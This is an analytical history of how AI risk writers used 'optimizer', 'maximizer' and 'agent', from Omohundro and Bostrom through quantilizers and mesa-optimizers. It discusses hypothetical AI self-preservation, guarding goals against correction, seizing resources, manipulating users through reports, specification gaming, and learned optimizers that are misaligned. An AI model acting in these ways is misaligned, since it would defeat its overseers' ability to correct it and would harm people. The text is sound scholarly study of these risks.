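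By 2008 Omohundro had a separate argument for why an AI would have a component that states its goals. Programmers may leave an AI's goals implicit in an algorithm. Before the AI rewrites itself, it has to make sure that the new version will serve the same goals, so it needs a clear statement of them. Otherwise an AI that loves books could start burning them after a mutation or after listening to an arsonist. According to the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), self-improving systems will clarify their goals and "represent them as economic utility functions".

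Yudkowsky had offered no such argument when he put a utility function into the middle of his optimization process. Omohundro's argument is a good reason for a self-modifying system to keep some record of its goals, but a weaker reason for that record to be a utility function, since a list of rules might do, or a set of tests that every new version has to pass. The argument also applies only to systems that deliberately rewrite themselves, because an AI that engineers retrain from outside does not need to check its new versions.

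Later authors could make the argument without assuming that an AI contains a utility function as a component. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales restated it as a prediction that advanced AIs will "behave as if maximising expected utility".

### The drives and their exceptions

If an AI does maximize expected utility, Omohundro's "drives" follow from arithmetic. Suppose a chess robot estimates that it will win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and that there is a 5% chance someone will unplug it for good before the next one. Removing that danger would raise its expected wins by 50, so the robot will accept any method that loses it fewer than 50 games. More computers would also help it win, and its utility function gives no weight to who owns them. At the Summit, Omohundro said that the chess machine would even want to build a spaceship to reach the resources in space. He called such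 systems "devices for converting resources into expected utility".

Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so a different utility function could weaken or remove them. For example, a robot that valued only today's games would lose nothing by being unplugged tomorrow. The exact wording of the goal also matters. If the robot's utility is the number in an internal register that counts its wins, the easiest way to raise it is to change the number without playing, which would achieve nothing if its utility were the number of games it actually won.

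The robot will normally protect its utility function as well. If someone gave it a new one that also rewarded checkers, it would play less chess in future, which is a loss by its present standard. But Omohundro listed three situations in which a system would change its utility function:

- The function refers to itself. For example, it might reward the system for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero.
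- The function takes up so much storage that deleting the parts it will probably never use is worth it.
- The change works as a threat. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman. A system can add a taste for revenge to its utility function and let its rivals see it.

Suppose an attack would cause the system a loss of 100 and has a 20% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 20. If the system's visible desire for revenge cuts that chance to 1%, and taking revenge after an attack would add 50 to the loss, the expected loss falls to 1.5.

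Omohundro pointed out that all of these exceptions arise because the utility function is a physical thing. The precautions he expected, such as copying the function and locking the copies in safe places, arise for the same reason. A machine without a separate utility function could lock away only its whole program.

In 2013 Omohundro added that a system may agree to have its goals changed if the alternative is worse. A very poor system might adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products in exchange for payment, and a defeated military system might accept partly altered goals to avoid destruction.

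### Homo economicus

Economists sometimes call their idealized maximizer "Homo economicus". Omohundro noted that the name is ironic because this model describes people badly, but he expected it to describe AIs much better.

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this model in December 2008. Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson's analyses of future AI contained "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only cheaper and more numerous. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson (2008) found this odd, because people usually complain that economic models are not human enough. The people in them are typically selfish, know everything and make no mistakes. He wrote that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs.

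Hanson did not think the model was accurate. He compared it to the frictionless surfaces of physics and said that what matters is which false assumption would be most misleading in a given case. He suggested adding to the model that AIs can copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds. They might also trade parts of their minds, or reveal their inner workings to prove they will keep a promise.

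Yudkowsky's reply appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book that collects their posts. He wrote that AIs "are more like economic agents than humans are", but he thought the models left out an AI's ability to expand its hardware and redesign its software, which would bring far steeper returns than speed or numbers alone. He also feared that AIs would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of their legal systems. Hanson answered that economists have many detailed models of how products improve, and that trade in mind parts already covered expansion and redesign. He thought the dispute was about how easy such improvements are.

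So neither man questioned whether an AI would choose like a maximizer. Yudkowsky wanted to open the black box to see how an AI could improve itself, not to check whether it contained a utility function.

### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known maximizer in this literature, an AI that makes paperclips, is older than Omohundro's argument. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who make a serious mistake in designing an AI's goal system. They produce "a superintelligence whose top goal is the manufacturing of paperclips", which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

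*Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a wiki entry, explains that paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build an AI to maximize them and the goal stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The entry also shows how interchangeable the three words had become, with "maximizer" in the title and "an extremely powerful optimizer (a highly intelligent agent)" in the text.

Bostrom's paperclip example works only if the AI always counts more paperclips as better and gives no weight to anything else. The manager of a paperclip factory may also have making paperclips as a top goal at work, but stops when the warehouse is full and goes home. The word "maximizer" suggests both conditions, but a reader wouldn't infer either of them from "agent".

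### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom made two general claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, which begins, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He restated the thesis as the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and Bostrom noted that it does not make any particular one easy to build.

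In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that several instrumental values are "convergent", meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". They are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

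Bostrom repeated both theses almost word for word in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He dropped the words "axes" and "possible agents" from the orthogonality thesis, and in the instrumental convergence thesis he changed "many intelligent agents" to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents".

Neither thesis mentions utility or maximizing. Bostrom credited Omohundro with pioneering the second thesis but did not adopt his account of how AIs become rational. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reasons to file their tax returns, he wrote, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them.

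Bostrom was sceptical that agents would remove all their inconsistencies. Someone who thinks that each horse in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if that horse wins. Buying both tickets costs $1.20 and returns exactly $1. Bostrom denied that such bets give agents "any strong general instrumental reasons to seek to iron out all probabilistic incoherency". An agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, loses little. He was writing about beliefs, but the same reply applies to the traveller who stays in New York because the trip costs too much.

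The orthogonality thesis is easiest to accept for an expected-utility maximizer, because someone could replace its utilities without changing its probabilities or its reasoning. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version of the thesis. He argued from AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computing power, and also from agents that could physically exist. In a draft, he wrote that the utility-function picture of a rational agent "maps perfectly onto the Orthogonality thesis". One reader who commented on the draft on the discussion site LessWrong respected the mathematics but was wary of philosophical claims built on it, and expected "subtle or subtly unjustified equivocation". The worry is reasonable, because a system may not keep its goals and its reasoning in separate parts that can be replaced independently.

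Bostrom briefly considered systems too alien to have anything like beliefs or desires, and suggested "optimization process" as a more neutral term for them than "cognitive system". But he still required that such a system could be "motivated to pursue any given final goal".

### Does the danger require a maximizer?

A novelist halfway through a book has a reason to stay alive, because otherwise the book won't get finished. The convergence thesis adds little to this point about survival, and it applies even if the novelist isn't maximizing anything. Bostrom wrote that agents would, under fairly wide conditions, care about their own survival "to some degree". How far they would go to survive depends on what else they care about.

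Bostrom's conclusion about AI is much stronger. An AI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats, which could include people. This goal is extreme because it can never be completed and the AI has no competing goals. The philosopher John Danaher noticed this assumption. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that Bostrom's book does not define "final goal". Bostrom seemed to suppose that an AI *could* have final goals that are stable and overwhelming, and he used this possibility to answer critics of the orthogonality thesis. But a goal can be final without being overwhelming, as the novelist's is.

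Bostrom also argued that an AI with a modest goal could seek unlimited resources, and this argument did depend on the AI being a maximizer. In a footnote to the 2012 paper he imagined "an expected-utility-maximizing agent" whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be quite certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specifications. Suppose one check makes it 99% sure, a second 99.9% and a third 99.99%. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but always adds some. If the AI has nothing better to do and checking uses up nothing it values, it will keep checking and acquiring resources to check with. An AI with the same final goal that was satisfied with 99.9% certainty would stop after the second check.

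Bostrom's theses, as he worded them, require only that an agent have final goals. The catastrophe also requires either an unlimited goal that outweighs everything else, or a system that keeps taking the best available action even after its goal is almost certainly met. Expected-utility maximizers with simple goals can easily have both properties, which may be why so few writers at the time distinguished between them.

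### Optimization power as a property of agents

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, had the same trouble with the word "intelligence" that Yudkowsky had in 2004. People associate it with good qualities such as honesty. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly on the grounds that criminality falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that AI researchers instead use the word to mean "optimal goal fulfillment in a wide variety of environments", and called this "optimization power".

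Muehlhauser and Helm took the term "optimization power" from Yudkowsky but based their definition on one by Shane Legg. Yudkowsky's measure counts how small a target an outcome hits, whether or not an agent is responsible, while Legg's definition concerns how well an agent achieves its goals. Muehlhauser and Helm said that theirs applied to "any agent—human, animal, machine, or otherwise". A thermostat that scores 5 bits by Yudkowsky's measure has hardly any optimization power in their sense, because it does one thing in one kind of environment. Natural selection has some only if we count it as an agent with goals. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which Muehlhauser wrote with Anna Salamon the same year, returned to Yudkowsky's idea of dividing optimization power by the resources used, but it too treated that power as something an agent has.

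Muehlhauser and Helm then replaced "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer". They wrote that such a machine need not be conscious or understand anything as long as it is very good at achieving its goals. In a footnote, however, they specified that they meant a machine with "a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs". They excluded the reinforcement learning agents of the time, which might tamper with their own reward and might never become superintelligent. The neutral word "superoptimizer" therefore meant a specific design, much as "optimization process" had for Yudkowsky in 2008.

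Some of their examples depend on the system being a maximizer. Suppose programmers tell a superoptimizer to satisfy as many human desires as possible. People's desires conflict, so even a planet-wide utopia might satisfy only 90% of them. Rewiring everyone's brain to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground could satisfy 100%. A maximizer would choose the rewiring, but a system that aimed to satisfy desires and accepted 90% as enough could build the utopia.

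They also compared the machine to a "Golem Genie", which has enormous power and takes its instructions completely literally. Their definition of optimization power covers the genie's power but not its literalness, which is an extra assumption about how the machine interprets its goals.

### Early usage side by side

The terms these authors used are a poor guide to what kind of system their arguments required. Yudkowsky's arguments about an "optimizer" and Omohundro's about "devices" required expected-utility maximizers, for example, but only some of Bostrom's arguments about "agents" required maximizers.

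| Date | Author | Words for the system | What the argument needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Bostrom | "a superintelligence whose top goal is the manufacturing of paperclips" | An unlimited goal that outweighs everything else |
| September 2007 | Omohundro | "devices for converting resources into expected utility" | An expected-utility maximizer that can change itself |
| March 2008 | Omohundro | An agent that behaves "as if it maximizes the expected utility" | An as-if maximizer at first, then a stored utility function for the system to protect |
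| September 2008 | Yudkowsky | "an optimizer that would steer the future anywhere" | A model of the world and a utility function over outcomes |
| 2012 | Bostrom | "many intelligent agents" | Final goals, plus maximizing in the case of the 32 paperclips |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Helm | "machine superoptimizer" | A utility function that the machine maximizes and takes literally |

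## Tools, limited optimizers and agents: the first distinctions, 2012 to 2017

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the assumption that an advanced AI would be an agent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he explained why he did not plan to recommend the institute, where Yudkowsky worked, to donors. One of his main objections was that it seemed to neglect the difference between a "tool" and an "agent".

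### Software that displays its plan

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky wrote that no single "parameter to be maximized" drives the software, so it has no reason to trick anyone. He allowed that an observer could find a utility function to match what it does, but said this is true of any behaviour, as Roko had in 2008. He didn't think that having such a function made Google Maps an agent.

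Karnofsky described two programs that both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and other actions that score well. *Tools versus agents*, a post about this distinction, gives the example of an AI asked to "prevent human suffering". The AI comes up with one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. If the plan to kill everyone scores higher, an agent carries it out, while a tool shows it to a person, who can reject it.

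Karnofsky's tool is an optimizer in the search sense, because it goes through options and scores them, but it isn't an agent in the sense that mattered to risk writers. He also denied that it is a maximizer, although the word "maximize" appears in its first step. The two are consistent because the program looks for the option with the highest score but does nothing to bring about a high score in the world.

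Karnofsky complained that the institute's favourite sources assumed what they needed to show. Omohundro, for example, had defined an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting. The closest thing to an answer Karnofsky could find was an older passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals "in order to decide how to think". Yudkowsky argued that such an AI has to act as a powerful optimization process to gather knowledge and pick good answers from all the possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague, and thought ordinary software was evidence against the idea that powerful optimization processes can't run as tools. He seems right about that passage, because finding a rare good answer counts as optimization by Yudkowsky's own measure but doesn't require a goal about anything outside the computer.

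He also replied to objections he had heard in conversation. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting it. If people wanted a self-improving system, they could run the improvement process for a set number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. Some had told him that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky answered that people that reckless would be unlikely to use a theory of Friendly AI, so it would make more sense to stop them with security measures.

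### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied the same year. He pointed out that real route planners do not check every route. Many use shortcuts such as weighted A*, a search method that guarantees a result within a known factor of the best one. If the factor is 1.5 and the fastest route takes 100 minutes, the program may return a route that takes 150. He argued that on harder problems an AI would get nowhere near the best answer. The answer it found would depend on both its utility function and which answers its algorithms could easily invent.

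This separates optimizers from maximizers, which is surprising in a defence of the Singularity Institute. But Yudkowsky made the point to show how much of the design Karnofsky had left unspecified. He did not discuss whether a system that finds good plans, rather than the best one, would be less dangerous.

Yudkowsky's more important objection was about the display. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could verify that the protein would fold as promised. If the programmers require the AI to make its plans understandable, it has to predict how the user will react to different reports and choose between them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI reports, with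 99.999% reliability, that the user will soon die of it. The user despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

The disagreement is about what the program searches over. Karnofsky's tool searches over plans and displays the best one in a fixed format. If a program also searches over reports and scores them by their effect on the reader, each report is an action and the program is an agent that acts through a screen. Karnofsky's definition of a tool excludes such a program. A fixed format works well for driving directions, but it may not be enough for a plan that no human can understand. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

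He also doubted that most software works like Google Maps. Computers reallocate memory without asking, cars apply stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described writing programs to answer questions and, once the answers were reliable, letting the programs act on them with as little human input as possible. The administrator wrote that "Question-answerer->tool->agent is a natural progression".

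### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, developed that idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay that was later revised. Branwen's first argument is economic. Drivers want good directions only because they want to arrive, and they would rather not drive at all. Having a person approve every decision also slows a system down. If human review accounts for half the delay in each trade, better software can at most double a trading system's speed.

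Human reviewers also contribute less as software gets better. In "advanced chess", a human plays with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, victories increasingly came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, even mouse slips.

Branwen's second argument is that agents will also be better at thinking, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. Suppose a drug works only above some unknown dose, and there are 1,000 possible doses. A program that tests the middle dose first, then uses each result to rule out half of the remaining doses, can find the lowest one that works in about 10 tests, while testing every dose would take 1,000. Branwen also points to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by learning to predict human moves and superhuman level by playing against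 itself.

Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent can match any tool by only answering questions, and that it does better wherever other actions help. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof is about the best possible agent, so it doesn't show that agents are easier to build. Branwen concedes that they are harder to implement and can take much more computation to train.

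Branwen uses "agent" broadly. His list of actions includes which part of an image a neural network attends to, how long it computes, and how large its training steps are. The argument is persuasive for agents in that sense, but they include a program that picks ten doses to test, which has no reason to avoid being switched off. The argument therefore does not show that better systems will have the kind of goals Omohundro worried about.

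Karnofsky had separated optimizers from agents, but Branwen expected the market to favor systems that were both. This economic argument is about systems that act in the outside world, and companies did later build language models into agents of that kind. The argument doesn't depend on maximizers. A trading program can displace its human reviewer by being faster, even if it comes nowhere near maximizing expected utility.

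### What MIRI's formal work assumed

By then, the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers still modeled advanced AI as a maximizer in their formal work. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to give the claims of Omohundro and Bostrom a mathematical basis.

Their model universe consists of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent acts in each region, and some actions are possible only with certain resources. Utility is the sum of the values the agent assigns to the regions' final states. Benson-Tilsen and Soares first write that the agent "attempts" to bring about a highly valued state. In the next sentence it "simply takes the best possible strategy":

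$$A := \underset{\text{feasible strategies}}{\arg\max}\; U(\text{final state}).$$

Many agents attempt things, but only a maximizer always takes the best possible strategy.

They then prove that if the agent doesn't care about a region, and resources from there would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This assumes that collecting the resources yields at least as much as it uses up. The result also holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it loses there.

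A toy version uses strings of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to get one unit of energy, and can use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1111, where the agent values each 1 at 0.1, and another region reads 0000, where it values each 1 at 1. If the agent destroys one of the people's bits and uses the energy to flip a 0 in the other region, it loses 0.1 and gains 1. It therefore destroys all four of the people's bits, and its utility rises from 0.4 to 4.

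Benson-Tilsen and Soares are frank that the model is a simplification. They write that literal maximization of expected utility is intractable in any realistic environment, and that assuming it comes close to assuming omniscience. Their agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model handles self-preservation only crudely. (Omohundro's chess robot would need a special rule under which it loses all its useful actions if someone unplugs it.)

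They do predict, however, that if a true maximizer would strip a region, a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates one would very likely do so too, provided it could work out how. This seems reasonable. But they conclude more broadly that powerful AI systems "will not avert convergent instrumental incentives by default", and the model can't support that for systems that don't approximate maximizers.

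They saw two possible solutions. One was to keep the maximizer and find a better utility function. They cited 2015 work by Soares and colleagues on goals that would remove some of the bad incentives, such as the incentive to deceive people who want to change the AI's goals. The other was to avoid building powerful maximizers, an approach researchers called "limited optimization".

### Quantilizers

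The obvious limited optimizer is Simon's satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that this rule doesn't exclude extreme plans. A satisficer that needs only 1,000 paperclips could build a powerful paperclip maximizer, which would certainly make that many.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a way to make "good enough" precise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a blog post about her work, describes an AI that picks at random from the top few percent of actions. It needs a utility function, a fraction $q$, and a base distribution $\gamma$, which might give each action the probability that a human would take it. The AI ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total base probability of $q$. It then chooses among those in proportion to their base probabilities:

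$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An action on the boundary gets the remaining probability. With $q = 1$, the AI imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer over the actions that have nonzero probability under $\gamma$.

No action ever becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. Suppose each action also has a hidden cost $c(a)$, at least zero, that the utility function leaves out. Then

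$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

If a quantilizer with $q$ set to 1% chooses among 1,000 equally likely plans for making money on the stock market, it picks at random from the 10 most profitable. Each of those has a probability of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, so the expected hidden cost is at most 100 times the baseline, which is the expected cost of picking at random from all 1,000. If the most profitable plan would also crash the market and cost everyone else $1 billion, and the other plans do no harm, the baseline is $1 million. The quantilizer would cause $100 million of damage on average, and a maximizer would cause $1 billion.

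The quantilizer is an optimizer in the sense that it searches through possible actions and ranks them with a utility function, but it is designed to usually choose an action other than the best one. If we treat each plan as an outcome, its choices score between 6.6 and 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, depending on which of the ten plans it draws, while a maximizer always scores 10. Earlier writers had noted that a system could optimize without maximizing, and Taylor gave a formal design for one, with a bound on the damage.

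A quantilizer can also be described as a maximizer, though. The LessWrong wiki entry *Quantilization* lists a September 2015 post by Taylor titled "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint". If the best 10 plans each start with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and no plan may become more than 100 times as likely, expected utility is highest when each of those 10 has a probability of 1 in 10. So the quantilizer maximizes expected utility, provided its options are probability distributions over plans and the limit is part of the problem. Whether a system is a maximizer again depends on what an observer counts as its options.

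MIRI also argued that quantilizing could avoid the satisficer's problem. If people would hardly ever hand a decision to a powerful maximizer, the base distribution gives that action a very low probability, and the quantilizer can't raise that probability by more than a factor of $1/q$.

### Limits of the bound

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the ten most profitable plans would all crash the market, the expected damage is $10 million for a random pick and $1 billion for the quantilizer, which is as much as for a maximizer and exactly the most the bound allows.

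A quantilizer's safety also conflicts with its usefulness. Suppose only one in a million of the plans that people would try cures a disease. A quantilizer with $q$ at 1% would find such a plan once in 10,000 attempts. It would find one reliably only if $q$ were about one in a million, and the expected harm could then be a million times the baseline.

Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave badly when they choose repeatedly. With three choices in a row and $q$ at 1%, a harmful sequence can become a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as it would be without quantilizing. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* later extended quantilization to sequences of decisions, assuming that the harm at each step is independent of the harm at other steps. It gives an algorithm that is not fundamentally harder to run than ordinary optimization.

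Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked when the guarantee applies. The guarantee works best if everything the utility function leaves out is harmful or neutral. Suppose instead that 10 of the 1,000 plans each have $1 billion in hidden costs, and another 10 each have $1 billion in hidden benefits. The average hidden effect is zero, but the quantilizer may draw only from the harmful ten. Carey proved that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the harm is limited but the benefit is not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain maximizing.

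Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score given to the AI differed from the real one. In one, the real score rewarded a one-legged robot for hopping forward and staying up, but the AI's score rewarded leaning forward, so a reinforcement learning agent learned to lean over and fall. In a pinball game, another agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on human play got better real scores than the reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping task, with $q$ at 1%, and somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball was the only task covered by the theoretical guarantee, so it should have been the best case for quantilizers.

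A quantilizer does not automatically escape instrumental convergence either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses. For example, if nine of ten equally likely outcomes require the system to keep running, and utilities are assigned at random, the quantilizer will end up in one of those nine about 90% of the time. A base distribution in which systems usually accept shutdown would change that figure, so again much depends on $\gamma$. LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

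### Optimization daemons

Around 2016, writers close to MIRI also began to discuss optimizers that nobody designed, which arise inside a system as a by-product of some other optimization process. They called these "optimization daemons". In their usual example, natural selection favoured genes that spread, and this process produced humans, who have goals of their own and use contraception even though it limits the spread of their genes.

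In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen raised a related worry that an intelligent tool will have planners built into it, and that one of them, while "planning how to plan", might discover dangerous instrumental goals and act on them. Such a planner could start up in the middle of a single calculation, whereas natural selection took millions of years to shape humans. People used "daemon" for both kinds of case.

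The term "daemon" also did not distinguish between searching for options, having a different objective from the outer process, and acting in the world to protect that objective. Humans do all three, so the example of humans gave no reason to separate them. But delivery software whose objective is the highest profit might contain a routine that looks for the shortest tour of the warehouses. That routine is an optimizer inside another optimizer, and its objective isn't profit, but it won't do anything to stop a programmer from deleting it. The word "daemon" suggests a spirit with a will of its own, which made the dangerous case sound like the normal one. In 2019 researchers replaced it with "mesa-optimizer".

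## The word "optimizer" is divided, 2018 to 2020

Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that lower a loss. As neural networks improved, it became important to know whether the networks it produces are optimizers too. A network that wins at a game might compare the likely results of different moves, or it might apply thousands of rules of thumb that happened to work in training. Its programmers did not write either method and could not easily tell which one the network used.

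### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) that he sometimes worried about people putting optimizers into their code without realizing it. For example, they might train a network to control a machine, and the network that earns the most reward might be one that itself searches for good actions. The measure it uses to score those actions may match the reward in training but not later, and the network could then bring about outcomes nobody wanted. Filan hoped for a definition of "optimizer" that people could apply to a program's source code before running it.

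In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed testing whether goals are the easiest guide to what a thing will do. The test was not much use for this purpose, because anyone with a program's source code can work out what it will do without mentioning goals.

Another kind of definition looks at results. A system optimizes some quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Filan gave two counterexamples. Without its cap, a bottle would lose its water to evaporation or spills, so by this definition the cap optimizes for water in the bottle. In fact it is just a rigid object, designed by someone who wanted the water to stay in. (Filan credited this example to Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher.)

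Yudkowsky's message-length test excludes the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a shorter description than any goal. So Filan added the example of his own liver, which is much harder to describe. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would leave him with more money in the bank. It still seems wrong to say the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

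One commenter suggested that such things are "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan answered that, under the proposed definition, the earth's crust would be downstream of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns. Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on even if people tried hard to remove it, whereas an ordinary cap stays on only in normal conditions. Filan thought a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

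### Search inside the network

The best-known attempt at a definition came a year later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) called a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The paper distinguished what a system is optimized *to do* from what it optimizes *for*. A designer optimized the bottle cap to hold water in, but the cap doesn't optimize for anything. Evolution likewise gave plants rules that work, but human brains, which it also produced, are optimizers because they can search for plans of their own.

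A trained network that fits the definition is a *mesa-optimizer*. The prefix comes from a Greek word meaning "below" and is meant as the opposite of "meta". The training algorithm is the *base optimizer*, and it selects networks by the *base objective*, such as reward. The *mesa-objective* is the one the network uses in its own search. Hubinger and colleagues hoped these terms would replace "optimization daemon", which they thought made people imagine something human. They stressed that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself, not a smaller agent inside it.

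"Risks from Learned Optimization" used a third term, *behavioral objective*, for the objective an observer would infer from a system's behaviour. Every system has one, even a brick, by the same construction that Roko had called trivial in 2008.

Evan Hubinger gave a less trivial example in a 2021 episode of Filan's podcast, AXRP. OpenAI Five was a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. It looked as if it was trying to win, but that didn't establish whether it contained the goal of winning. Hubinger guessed that it was mostly a "grab bag of heuristics" that training had selected because they won games.

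The internal difference matters because two networks can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, networks are trained to reach doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. One network may search for routes to doors and another for routes to red things. Both get full reward in training, but in a maze with blue doors and some other red object, the second network heads for the red object. The second network is "pseudo-aligned", meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in general.

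Hubinger and colleagues also offered a toy model of when training would produce a mesa-optimizer. Suppose the base optimizer has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend, on an environment with $N$ situations that each call for a different policy. It can spend bits on tuning the network's fixed responses, but it has to spread them over all $N$ situations. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search procedure that supplies $x$ bits in whichever situation comes up. The total for each situation is

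$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 100 bits and each bit of search takes 10 bits to build. With two situations, tuning alone provides 50 bits for each, while putting all 100 bits into search provides only 10 for each. With 100 situations, tuning provides 1 bit for each, while search still provides 10. So a more varied environment favours a network that searches.

A preference for simple programs may also favour search, because a program that can solve any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. But limits on running time favour stored rules. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues thought that the AI systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, but that later systems might. They conceded that this would be hard to check, partly because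 there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer.

On AXRP, Filan showed that the internal definition can be awkward to apply. He described a program that finds the shortest path through a maze. Its variable "my_utility" is the length of the path, but a careless programmer has set "my_maximizer" to a function that minimizes. Hubinger said that the program's real objective was therefore the negative of "my_utility", and that people would need to understand what the parts of a network do before they could identify its objective.

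Filan also asked whether "mesa-optimizer" was the right category, since a lookup table that copied every move of a dangerous optimizer would presumably be just as dangerous. Hubinger replied that training was very unlikely to find such a table, because it would have to store the right move even for situations that never came up in training. This is a good reason not to worry about giant tables, but it is less reassuring about networks that combine learned rules with a little search. Hubinger agreed that the definition might not cover every kind of model worth worrying about.

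### Selection and control

Demski replied to the paper in *Selection vs Control* (2019). He thought people used "optimizer" for two clusters of things, and that Hubinger and colleagues had defined only one.

In *selection*, a process can try any candidate, see how good it is, and try another. Only the final choice matters, so gradient descent can go through millions of bad settings of a network's weights without doing any harm. A *control* process gets one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile flies a single path, and each turn affects which turns it can make next.

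This makes control harder to measure in bits. A selection process has explicit candidates, so an observer can compare the chosen one with a random pick. With the missile, the observer has to imagine other flights and decide what an "unoptimized" one would look like. The observer may also have to infer the target, because a controller doesn't need to represent it internally.

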